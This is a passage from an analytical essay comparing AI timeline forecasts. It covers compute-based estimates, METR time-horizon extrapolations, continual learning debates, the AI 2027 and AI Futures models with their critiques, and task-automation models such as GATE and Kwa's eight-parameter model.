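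Erdil used this to estimate when remote work would be fully automated. If chips keep improving at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ operations a year, or about 10²⁶ a second. Eight billion human brains, at an assumed 10¹⁵ operations a second each, come to a little under 10²⁵, so the chips would have about ten times the capacity of all human brains. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips provided only about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second. Erdil's median estimate was about 20 years away, and he gave a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less.

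The weak point is the assumption that AI needs as much computation as a brain to do a person's work. Estimates of how much computation a brain does are very uncertain, and Erdil says it is unclear whether AI will be more or less efficient than the brain. His other calculation extended Nvidia's revenue growth until revenue matched the roughly $20 trillion a year that he estimated the world pays for remote work. This gave seven or eight years, which he lengthened because fast-growing industries usually slow down. Nvidia hasn't slowed so far. Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) that sales had doubled in a year. Another year of growth makes the seven-year extrapolation look more plausible, though it doesn't refute a 20-year forecast.

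Ho applies the paradox to everyday work. In early 2025, METR found that the best AI could do software tasks that take people about an hour with 50% success. Most emails take less than an hour to write, so Ho asks why people were still writing them.

One of Ho's answers is that a time horizon applies only to a particular kind of task. A similar calculation for chess would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s. METR's tasks came mostly from software. On a test of simple computer use, with tasks that took people about two minutes each, the best AI in spring 2025 scored just over 40%, compared with 73% for people. The gap was still large in January, when METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because of poor perception. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. One model's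 horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

Making coffee isn't a cognitive task, so it doesn't count towards AGI. Reading a screen does.

Ho also points out that 50% success isn't good enough for most jobs. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. On the model Ho looked at, four times better odds of success went with a task about four times shorter. If H is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate q is then roughly

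H × (1 − q)/q.

With H at 60 minutes, this gives 15 minutes at 80% success, as METR found, and 36 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is uncertain because METR had too little good data at such high success rates. The people METR hired for comparison also failed about half of the hour-long tasks, although Ho notes that many lacked the expertise, or got bored and gave up, partly because the pay encouraged quitting.

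These ratios may mean only a few years of delay. A factor of 99 is about 6.6 doublings. At the seven months per doubling that METR estimated in 2025, the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by just under four years. If horizons doubled every four months, it would trail by a little over two years. At seven months per doubling, the same arithmetic puts visual computer use three to four years behind software. The arithmetic fails if the weaker skill improves more slowly than software does, so people who expect decades of delay need to defend the assumption that it will.

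Ho's remaining answer is that real tasks come bundled with others. He went through emails he had received and found that an AI would have needed information it didn't have to answer them: whether he wanted the job on offer, what he had said in an earlier conversation about a project, or how Epoch worked internally. Connecting the AI to his calendar would be easy. Recording every conversation in the office would raise privacy and security problems, and many colleagues would object. A new human assistant who had heard none of the conversations couldn't answer the emails either, so much of this delay is in adoption.

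On current evidence, Moravec's paradox better supports a gap of a few years between the coding milestones and AGI than Erdil's gap of two decades, which depends heavily on his assumptions about computing power and revenue.

### Learning on the job

Within a few months, a human assistant would pick up most of what Ho's AI lacked. Patel argues that large companies haven't transformed their work with AI mainly because it can't learn this way. He had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these short, self-contained language tasks. He was more bothered that they never got better at them, whereas his human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and learning what his audience liked.

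He compares it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and ordinary use doesn't change them. So a model loses what it learned in a session when the session ends, such as the style that Patel's model picked up when he rewrote a few of its paragraphs. A model capable of continual learning would keep such lessons and build on them. Training a model further on each day's work is risky because new training tends to damage older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

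Notes are the usual substitute, but Patel's experience is a reason not to rely too much on AI's skill at reading them. His coding agent periodically compressed its session into a summary, then often undid a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

Patel guessed that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, more than three quarters of white-collar employment would have remained. But he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He expected AI's value to jump enormously when that happened, because copies working in different jobs could pool what they learned.

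Kokotajlo agreed with most of the essay but gave a 50% chance of continual learning arriving by the end of 2028. He argued that once AI speeds up algorithmic research, discoveries that seem likely to come in 2032 could come within the same year. He also thought continual learning could arrive gradually, with developers retraining a model on recent work every week and later every day. He considers continual learning and data efficiency the most plausible limits on today's methods, but thinks AI might automate AI research without overcoming them.

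In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt suspects that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but these are differences of degree, and developers are reducing them. They can also compensate with more practice and computation. A human lifetime of thought takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, while in 2025 Greenblatt expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. If AI learned as efficiently as the best people for the same computation, he argues, existing chips would already be enough for vastly superhuman AI. He therefore expects fully automated AI research to arrive before AI learns that efficiently.

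Patel wasn't persuaded that this kind of training is real learning. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that robotics is mainly a problem of algorithms, because people can learn to operate today's robots remotely with very little training. An AI that learned like a person would therefore largely solve it. The essay also quotes a comparison with the expert systems of earlier decades, for which specialists wrote out their reasoning as rules. Specialists now supply worked examples instead, and the need for so many suggests that the models lack something central to learning.

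Games give a cleaner test, because a new one requires learning that the model can't have done in training. *hurtling through 2026*, a check on forecasts for the year, found that Claude Fable beat one game in not much more time than a typical ten-year-old would need. It also appeared to use much less computation, at perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token against 10¹⁵ a second for the child's brain, which would be 25 times less if the model ran at, for example, 100 tokens a second. The comparison leaves out the computation spent on training the model and the child's first ten years. The author also gave a 20% chance to a harder forecast, that AI would match a top player with 50 hours' practice at the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, given similar practice time and no special preparation. Agents can play the game, but the attempt discussed seems to rely on software highly optimised for it, so it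 doesn't settle whether the forecast was met.

These results weaken the claim that AI can't learn quickly from new experience, but they don't show that it can keep the lessons for six months and combine them, which is what Patel wants from a video editor. A top expert can do this, so AGI would have to as well, and Patel's argument succeeds on this point. An automated coder (AC) could probably manage without this ability if it had good notes and a well-tested code base.

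The length of the delay then depends on how quickly AI research goes once AI does most of the coding. If Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a small factor, Patel's 2032 is easier to believe than Kokotajlo's 2028. Patel also thinks that a delay of a few years could become much longer if AGI doesn't arrive this decade. He estimated that the computation used to train the largest models had been growing more than fourfold a year and could not keep growing that fast after about 2030, because of limits on chips, power and money. If continual learning is still unsolved by then, developers will have to solve it with computing power that is growing much more slowly.

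## Forecasting models based on the length of tasks AI can do

The belief that real work is harder to automate than tests suggest has to be expressed as a number before a model can use it. One family of models expresses it as a length of time.

Ajeya Cotra did so in 2020, in a forecast known as biological anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, and took the human brain as a guide to how much computation the AI itself would need. In simplified form, her estimate of the training computation was

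F × H × N.

F is the computation the AI performs per second of experience, and N is the number of training examples. H is the horizon length, the average number of seconds of experience the AI needs to tell whether a change has made it better or worse. H might be about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be weeks for running a project whose success is clear only at the end.

In Cotra's model, late feedback therefore multiplies the compute needed for training. If the horizon length, H, rises from a minute to a week, training takes about 10,000 times as much compute. Developers would make up that difference in four years if effective compute grew tenfold a year. Cotra didn't know which horizon length would matter, so she spread her probability over short, medium and long ones. Her median was around 2050.

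METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks AI can do, whereas the similarly named "horizon length" in the biological anchors model measures the wait for feedback in training. METR can measure time horizons on existing AI systems, which helps forecasters because they can extend a trend instead of reasoning from comparisons with the human brain.

### A required time horizon

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to forecast when the superhuman coder (SC) of *AI 2027* will arrive. An AI system counts as an SC only if a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer.

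The simpler method extends METR's trend. In March 2025 the best AI had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic put the doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. They calculated when the horizon would reach the length an SC needs, added about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than they release. They also assumed progress would speed up as AI took over more of the research.

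Most of what people say about messy tasks and unwritten knowledge has to go into the required horizon. Lifland began with real work, where he thought an AI that could fairly consistently finish six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects. He then converted six months of real work into 10 years on METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. (These are working years of 2,000 hours.)

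He had two main reasons for the conversion. First, METR's tasks lack some of the difficulties of real projects, and he guessed that the most important of these was poor feedback. Second, the people METR timed were competent, but they weren't always experts and didn't know the code. On problems from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers.

So only part of the factor of 20 is an obstacle to AI. The rest corrects for human baseline times that came from people slower than the maintainers. The two parts are hard to separate, because the maintainers' speed comes partly from undocumented knowledge of the code, which an AI might also lack. Lifland's number covers task structure and tacit knowledge together, and a reader can't tell how much he allowed for each.

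Jurkovic required a time horizon of only 1.5 months, with an interval from 16 hours to two working years. He pointed out that METR's human testers had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes. An AI with a one-month horizon would be far ahead of them, and he thought it could automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues.

Lifland's requirement was 80 times higher than Jurkovic's, but both got a median of 2027 from this method. Their forecasts differed mainly in the late tail, where Lifland's 80% interval ended in 2039 and Jurkovic's in 2033.

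One reason is that both gave a large probability, 45% and 40%, to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. They assumed 10% less. If the first doubling takes T₁ and each later one takes a fraction d of its predecessor, then n doublings take

T₁ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d).

When d is less than 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total can never exceed T₁/(1 − d). With d = 0.9, that limit is ten times as long as the first doubling takes. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI would reach a horizon of any length within 45 months. The table applies this to the forecasters' requirements, before any speed-up from AI doing research.

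| Required 80% horizon (working time) | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |
| Any length at all | no limit | no limit | 45 at most |

If the doubling time stays constant, Lifland's stricter requirement delays the forecast date by more than two years. If each doubling takes less time than the last (the right-hand column), the delay is about eight months, and raising the requirement from 10 years to 1,200 adds only four more months. In that case, the date would hardly change even if real work were 100 times harder than METR's tasks.

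### The list of gaps

Lifland put significantly more weight on the other method, because it models the differences between tests and real work one by one instead of combining them into a single time horizon. It starts when AI saturates RE-Bench, the test of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, which they thought was about what the best human could achieve with eight hours per task. Their fitted curve reached that score in 2026, though the simulation used a wider range of dates that they guessed.

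An AI with that score would still have worked only on small, self-contained problems that a program could score at any moment. The forecasters listed what it would have to learn next as a series of milestones, each including all the earlier ones, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave their own estimates. The last column below relates each gap to the four proposed sources of delay. This classification is an interpretation, since the forecasters who made the list didn't organise it that way.

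| Gap | What the AI must newly be able to do | Lifland: median months (80% interval) | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | Source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long coding tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 | Task structure |
| Engineering complexity | Change code spread over more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 | Task structure, some tacit knowledge |
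| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests supplied by others | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 | Task structure, some organisational difficulty |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 | Task structure, some organisational difficulty |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 | Tacit knowledge, uneven skills |
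| Cost and speed | Do all this 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents as engineers | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 | None of the four |
| Other gaps | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 | Could be any |

Organisational difficulty has no row of its own, but it comes up most clearly in FutureSearch's reasons for the 18.3 months under feedback loops. FutureSearch argued that without tests to aim at, AI would have to work out the preferences of dozens of people, which are hard to read and keep changing, and remember enough to trade them off against one another. The human resources employee faces a similar problem after the merger. Engineers at an AI company also have to find out what vague requests mean, even though the company has fewer departments than a hospital.

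Lifland based his estimate of six months for the same gap on a series of guesses. Agents on RE-Bench could make several attempts and keep the best, and he guessed that removing this option would set progress back 1 to 18 months. He then raised the figure because real work can be much harder to evaluate than RE-Bench tasks, and lowered it because an AI that could already manage huge coding projects would have encountered plenty of poor feedback. He also worried that AI might keep improving on checkable tasks by trying many things and seeing what works, a skill that wouldn't carry over to vaguer work.

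Jurkovic used METR's ratings of how messy its tasks are to estimate how far AI lags on messier work. He looked up how long ago AI had reached, on the less messy tasks, the success rate it now had on the messier ones. The lag was 15 months for tasks under an hour and 7 months for longer ones. This is a better way to estimate a delay than intuition, although the figure for longer tasks relies on a success rate of only about 10%. The method also compares only METR's own tasks, and the messiest of those are probably tidier than much of what happens in a company.

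The estimates for specialisation are very low. Jurkovic allowed less than two weeks, because he thought companies could easily train a model further on their internal tasks and that AI would probably be best at tasks relevant to AI research anyway. His estimate is more plausible for an AI company than for a bank, but Bakal's agents had trouble with unwritten conventions, which is a reason to doubt that two weeks would be enough.

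The medians understate how much the gaps matter, because the estimates have long upper tails. Lifland's median for feedback loops is six months, but the average of the distribution he used is about 21 months. The simulation also links the gaps, with a correlation of 0.7, so when one is long, the others usually are too. This seems right. For instance, if AI's success on benchmarks depended heavily on instant scoring, it would probably struggle with both large codebases and vague goals. The linked gaps are part of the reason Lifland's 80% interval for this method ran past 2050.

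The simulation shortens the later gaps, however, because it assumes that AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Lifland's median guess was that an SC would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster. Computing power would still supply the other half of progress at its usual rate, so overall progress would be about 4.75 times faster. A gap that takes six months at the 2024 pace would then take under six weeks if AI reached it just before becoming an SC. The assumption favours an early date, since AI may need the abilities it still lacks at that stage to speed up research that much.

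This method gave Lifland a median of December 2028, which he revised to March 2030 in May 2025. The largest change, which accounted for eight months of the revision, was a better treatment of diminishing returns, the tendency of research to become harder as the easy discoveries run out. His combined allowance for parallel projects and specialisation was smaller, at about three months even at the 2024 pace.

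### One year or 125 years

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. Versions that start from coding uplift and revenue have since been added, but the original version uses METR's trend and forecasts the automated coder (AC) instead of the SC. The model drops the list of gaps, so a forecaster who believes in them has to raise the required horizon or add an optional extra gap after it.

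The model calculates how much effective compute an AC needs from three inputs the forecaster chooses: the present doubling time of the time horizon, the horizon required at 80% success, and the factor d by which doublings get easier or harder. It then simulates how quickly a leading company would reach that amount as its computing power and staff grow and AI does more of the research.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the required horizon was one year and Lifland's was 125 years. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland tested how much this difference affected the modelled date of AC. Starting from Kokotajlo's settings, he first changed the present doubling time from 4 months to his own 4.5, which moved AC from June to October 2028. He then raised the required horizon to 125 years, which moved AC to December 2029, within a month of the date his own settings gave. These two inputs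 therefore explain almost all the difference between their modelled AC dates.

A factor of 125 is about seven doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they would take 31 months, but the model's date for AC moved by only 14 months.

Lifland's comment gives only the totals, but the model's structure suggests where the other 17 months went. The seven extra doublings come last, when doublings have become easier. Suppose the present 80% horizon is one hour. It takes 11 doublings to reach a working year and 7 more to reach 125 working years. In December 2025 the group's median for d was 0.92. At that value, if effective compute kept growing at its present pace, the 12th doubling would take 1.8 months and the last seven together about 10. With d at 0.94, those seven would take about 13 months.

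The pace also changes in the full model. By the time AI has a one-year horizon, it is doing a lot of the research, so effective compute grows faster and the remaining doublings take less time. Slower growth in chips and staff towards the end of the decade lengthens them. The 14 months are the net result of these two effects.

Each doubling of the required horizon therefore made the forecast date about two months later. A difference of half a month in the present doubling time shifted the date by four months, as much as a fourfold disagreement about how long the hardest coding tasks are.

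The two forecasters disagreed widely about the required horizon for several reasons. One was that Kokotajlo thought AC needed a lower success rate. This could explain a good part of the gap, because METR found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If 50% success were enough, the required 80% horizon would fall by just over two doublings.

They also disagreed about how long the relevant tasks are, partly because they counted time differently when many people work in parallel. If 50 engineers build a system in two years, the task is 100 years long by total working time and two years long by the calendar. Total working time can overstate the task's length for an AI, because it includes meetings and handovers that the engineers needed because no single person could hold the whole system in mind. An AI that could do so might skip much of that work. Calendar time can understate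 the length, because it ignores how much the 50 engineers knew and did between them. Neither measure is obviously right, and organisational structure enters the model through the choice between them.

Kokotajlo also argued that an AC may not need to handle the longest tasks from the start. If it can do tasks long enough to improve AI quickly, its horizon may grow fast enough to stay ahead of whatever task comes next. Lifland said he didn't fully understand this argument. It is coherent, but it assumes that AI with a modest horizon speeds up research a great deal, which is much of what the forecast is supposed to establish.

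None of this gives a reliable way to measure the requirement. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The revision may have been sensible, but it shows that the number partly reflects how close AC feels to the forecaster.

Once AC arrives, the time horizon stops affecting the model's results, and the date of AGI depends largely on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Lifland expected AI to improve at research taste more slowly than Kokotajlo did, and using his value in Kokotajlo's settings lengthened the period from AC to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) from 1 year to 1.75 years. Coding and research taste are the only skills the model treats separately. It converts ability at AI research into general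 ability only roughly, with no input for how hard nursing administration or contract negotiation might be. The required horizon doesn't account for uneven skills outside AI companies either.

### Whether long doublings are easier

Everything above depends heavily on d. The AI Futures Project defends a value below 1 with two arguments, which Lifland sets out at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

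One argument is that an AI much better than people at every coding task would have an infinite time horizon on METR's scale, because it would complete any task that people can complete, however long it took them. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to go from minutes to infinity in a finite number of steps. Steady doubling would never reach infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

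As the AI Futures Project defines it, a time horizon compares AI with people, so an AI can have an infinite one without solving infinitely hard problems. It only has to succeed often enough on everything people can do. The group was answering a reader of its blog, who objected that even a godlike AI is a finite system whose horizon might grow from 10 years to 100 to 10,000 but would still be finite.

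There is still a difficulty, which Lifland and Jurkovic had noticed themselves. METR counts how often AI succeeds, not how often it beats a person. If success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, even a superhuman AI could eventually drop below 80%. Lifland tried to settle this by imagining human coders sped up 100 times. Suppose a coder has only a 2% chance of finishing some very long task on one attempt. With time for 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

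1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%,

which is above the 80% mark.

The calculation only holds if the coder can recognise which attempt worked. That's easy for a program with good tests. But on a vague project, where success is a matter of judgement or only becomes clear after years, the coder could make 100 attempts and have no reliable way to choose between them. The argument for infinite horizons is therefore weakest for messy tasks, which are the ones people who expect delays have in mind. A much better AI would presumably also be better at judging its own work, but that doesn't follow from its being faster.

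Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, it could double steadily for a long time and start growing faster only near the end. Lifland's best guess is that the change will be more gradual, so the acceleration should be noticeable earlier.

His other argument gives some reason to think so. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, and knowledge of one subject helps little with another. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, splitting up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Those skills are much the same across long projects, so an AI that improves at them should improve on many long tasks at once. Kokotajlo has a similar intuition about one-hour and one-year tasks.

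This is plausible for coding. It is less convincing if each kind of long project needs its own tacit knowledge, because then knowledge matters at long horizons as well. Lifland and Jurkovic also gave a 10% chance to the opposite pattern, in which each doubling is harder than the last. This might happen if developers had to train heavily on tasks of each new length. Long tasks yield few scores per dollar, so that possibility may deserve more than 10%.

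In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the *AI 2027* timelines. One of the main complaints was that the forecasters had put far too much weight on one superexponential curve, when many curves fit METR's few data points. Titotal fitted two that were nearly indistinguishable on the existing data, but by 2030 one predicted infinite task lengths and the other only a few months.

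Titotal also noticed that the formula for when the horizon becomes infinite, T₁/(1 − d), oddly doesn't contain the present horizon. If AI in 2025 had managed only tasks of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would have reached infinity on the same day.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that forecasters shouldn't change the present horizon alone. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a less capable AI must be facing harder ones. Lowering the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve to a later date. This reply is sound for the start of the curve. But T₁/(1 − d) doesn't contain the required horizon either, so the date stays below a fixed ceiling however high the forecaster sets the requirement. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and d at 0.92, the ceiling is 56 months, or a little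 under five years. The ceiling follows from the shape of the curve, so it stays the same however difficult real projects turn out to be.

Other parts of the critique led to corrections. Titotal had run the model backwards from 2025 and found that it described the past badly, and the group traced this largely to a bug. The code was supposed to raise the research speed-up gradually from 1.1 to 8.5, but halfway to the SC it gave 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Fixing the bug moved the median of the simpler method by nine months. The corrections, along with fixes for problems that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found and some smaller improvements, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered his probability of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

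The group accepted that its reasoning for superexponential growth had been underdeveloped and that the recent acceleration in METR's trend was weak evidence, but it still concluded that it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Lifland checked the curve against his intuitions by estimating how hard different doublings would be before looking at what his estimates implied for the formula. Judged by those estimates, the curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. Based on his coding experience, he thought substantial acceleration should begin at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. He kept the formula because he couldn't find a better one that was equally simple.

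The choice affects the forecast more than anything else discussed here. Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing d alone could move the model's AC date from 2028 to 2049. The shift can be smaller with other settings. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, a purely exponential trend put AC in 2034, five years later than his modelled date. If he also used the faster doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030.

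Kwa doubts that anyone can determine d from time horizons, because he considers them too poorly defined. He built a model that uses neither time horizons nor superexponential growth, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is still 2032. So we may learn more from the 2049 result about how fragile this forecasting method is than about when AC is likely to arrive.

People who think messy tasks or unwritten knowledge will delay AI have a more promising argument if they focus on d rather than the required horizon. They would have to show that long projects keep demanding new knowledge, or that AI can't learn from such projects without slow and expensive practice, so that doublings don't get easier. If d is 1, raising the required horizon from Kokotajlo's one year to Lifland's 125 years again adds 31 months at the present pace, and there is no limit to how much time higher requirements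 can add.

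## Forecasting models based on the share of work automated

A forecaster can estimate what share of people's work AI could do at each level of effective compute, instead of using time horizons. Someone who expects the last tasks to be hard can then state how much more compute those tasks will take.

### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. His endpoint is AI that does practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which is a lower standard than matching the top experts.

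In his definition, AI can "readily" do a task only if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and working methods, and could make those changes within a year if they prioritised them. The definition therefore accounts for some organisational obstacles. If a hospital would need three years to rearrange a ward around an AI, the ward's tasks don't count as readily automatable, even if the AI could perform each of them.

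Davidson's best guess was that training AI for all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it for 20% of them. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and he considered anything from one to eight plausible. There is little evidence about the size of the gap. A human brain is only about three times as big as a chimpanzee's, which suggests that a modest increase in scale can add a great deal of ability. But the gap could be wide if there is a long tail of hard tasks. AI has a huge advantage at tasks that reward memory and speed, so fairly simple methods may automate a fifth of all work long before anything can automate the rest.

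The effective compute of the largest training run is the efficiency of the software multiplied by the computation per dollar and the dollars spent. In a rough calculation, Davidson assumed it grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so closing a gap of four orders takes 8 years and closing a gap of eight takes 16. A more careful simulation gave 12 years for the four-order gap if AI didn't help with research and 5 years if it did. When he also varied the other inputs, the median fell to about 3 years, with a 10% chance of more than 12.

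Widening the gap does not by itself delay AGI, because the compute that AGI requires is a separate input. If the forecaster leaves that requirement unchanged, AI just starts automating work earlier, and its help with research may even bring AGI forward. To represent a stubborn tail of tasks as a delay, the forecaster has to fix the point at which AI reaches 20% and measure the gap forward from there. If AI reached 20% in 2027, for example, the rough calculation would put full automation in 2035 with a gap of four orders of magnitude and in 2043 with a gap of eight.

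Davidson's own median for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the biological anchors method gave for the same training requirements. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with updated inputs his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation and the world economy affect each other, turns the gap into a formula. Let C be the effective compute behind the best AI, T the amount needed to automate every task, G the gap in orders of magnitude, and f₀ the share of tasks already automated at the start. Between the beginning and the end of the gap, the share automated is

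f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + G) / G.

By default, f₀ is 10%, T is about 3 × 10³⁶ operations and G is about 5.9. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then automates another 15% of tasks. Because the automated share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, automating the last 10% of tasks takes the same multiple of compute as any other 10%, a factor of four to five. A wide gap in *GATE* therefore makes all the remaining work harder to automate, but it doesn't make the last few per cent harder than the rest. Users who expect the last tasks to be especially hard would need a different curve, which the framework allows.

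Difficult tasks also take more computation to run. *GATE* assumes that replacing one worker for a year takes at least 10¹⁵ operations on the easiest tasks and 10²⁴ on the hardest. It makes 10²⁸ operations a year available for running AI at the start of 2025, which would have been enough to replace only 10,000 people on the hardest tasks. AI could therefore be able to do every task before there is enough computing power for it to take over most of the work.

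In the model's basic version, an imaginary planner invests in AI knowing that full automation is possible. With an optional setting, the planner thinks automation might instead stall at, for example, 60%, and finds out only as AI gets that far. This doubt tends to reduce investment, so a widespread belief that the last tasks can't be automated could itself delay AGI somewhat.

### How the slowest task limits the rest

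Automating most tasks may add little to output if the tasks depend on one another. Economists often represent this with a constant-elasticity production function. In *GATE* it combines all tasks into one quantity of work,

Y = (∫₀¹ xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ),

where xᵢ is the amount of task i that people and AI get done. In words: raise the amount of each task to the power ρ, take the average over all tasks, and then undo the power. The number ρ expresses how well more of one task makes up for less of another. It equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, the measure economists usually quote. When ρ is just below zero, tasks replace one another fairly well. As it falls towards minus infinity, output comes to depend only on the scarcest task, in the way that a factory with 100 engines can't build more than 100 cars however many wheels it has.

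Suppose AI multiplies the amount of work done on a share f of tasks by s, while people carry on with the rest as before. Output then rises by a factor of

(f × s^ρ + 1 − f)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is −1, this is Amdahl's law. For any negative ρ, output has an upper limit even if AI does unlimited amounts of its share of the work. The table gives that limit.

| Share of tasks automated | ρ = −0.65 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 | ρ = −5 |
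|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 times | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 90% | 35 times | 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 99% | 1,190 times | 100 times | 10 times | 2.5 times |

*GATE* sets ρ to −0.65 by default and allows values from −5 to −0.2, so at 90% automation the choice of ρ can determine whether AI transforms output or barely changes it. The default comes from long-run estimates for whole economies. Tasks within one organisation over a few months are probably harder to substitute for one another, because there is less time to rearrange the work.

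Much of what organisation theorists call interdependence would enter a model through ρ, the substitution parameter. Hiring more nurses doesn't help a ward that is waiting for its pharmacist, which corresponds to a strongly negative ρ. But nobody has measured ρ for hospital wards or AI companies by counting hand-offs.

People can also move to the tasks that AI can't do. If AI takes over 90% of tasks and everyone moves to the other 10%, each of those gets ten times as many workers, and all the limits in that row rise tenfold. *GATE* assumes by default that people move without friction, but also offers a setting in which nobody moves. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because the remaining tasks can require tacit knowledge. An engineer who no longer has to code, for example, would need time to become a good judge of experiments.

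### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa's model, from a research note for METR, does without time horizons and has 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model. It consists of two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of AI software, and dS/dt is how fast it improves. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power contribute. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, which is why the first equation divides L by 1 − f. Kwa allows no substitution between tasks and assumes that AI does its share so fast that it never delays the research.

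In the second equation, C × S is effective compute and E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The curve rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off towards 100% without ever reaching it, so people always keep a small share of the work. Kwa chose this as a conservative assumption.

The median simulation in METR's note passes 99% automation of AI research and development in late 2032, though another passage of the note gives the middle of that year. Two inputs delay the date most.

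One parameter, β, represents diminishing returns to software research. When software becomes ten times as efficient, the next percentage gain becomes about twice as hard if β is 0.3 and ten times as hard if β is 1. Kwa sampled values between 0.3 and 1.

The other is slow automation, meaning a low value of v. The length of the tail of hard tasks depends on 1/v, which Kwa puts between 1.5 and 4.2. Near the top of the curve, cutting the remaining human share by a factor of ten, for instance from 10% to 1%, takes about 10^(1/v) times as much effective compute. That is a factor of 32 at the fast end of the range and about 16,000 at the slow end. Going from 1% to 0.1% takes the same factor again. The last tasks are therefore much harder to automate than under the straight line in *GATE*.

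Even so, neither input alone delays the median date much. With β at 0.9, the median is 2034, and slow automation pushes it into 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence behind it. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and got the ranges from other timeline models and from asking around, so the model largely shows what follows from views that forecasters already hold. He wanted to test it against past data, but there is hardly any because AI did so little research before 2025. The model does establish the narrower point that a long tail of difficult research tasks is compatible with 99% automation in the early 2030s, provided that effective compute keeps growing at roughly today's pace.

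It says nothing about when AI will manage the tasks outside AI research that AGI also requires.

### Extending the trend in coding uplift

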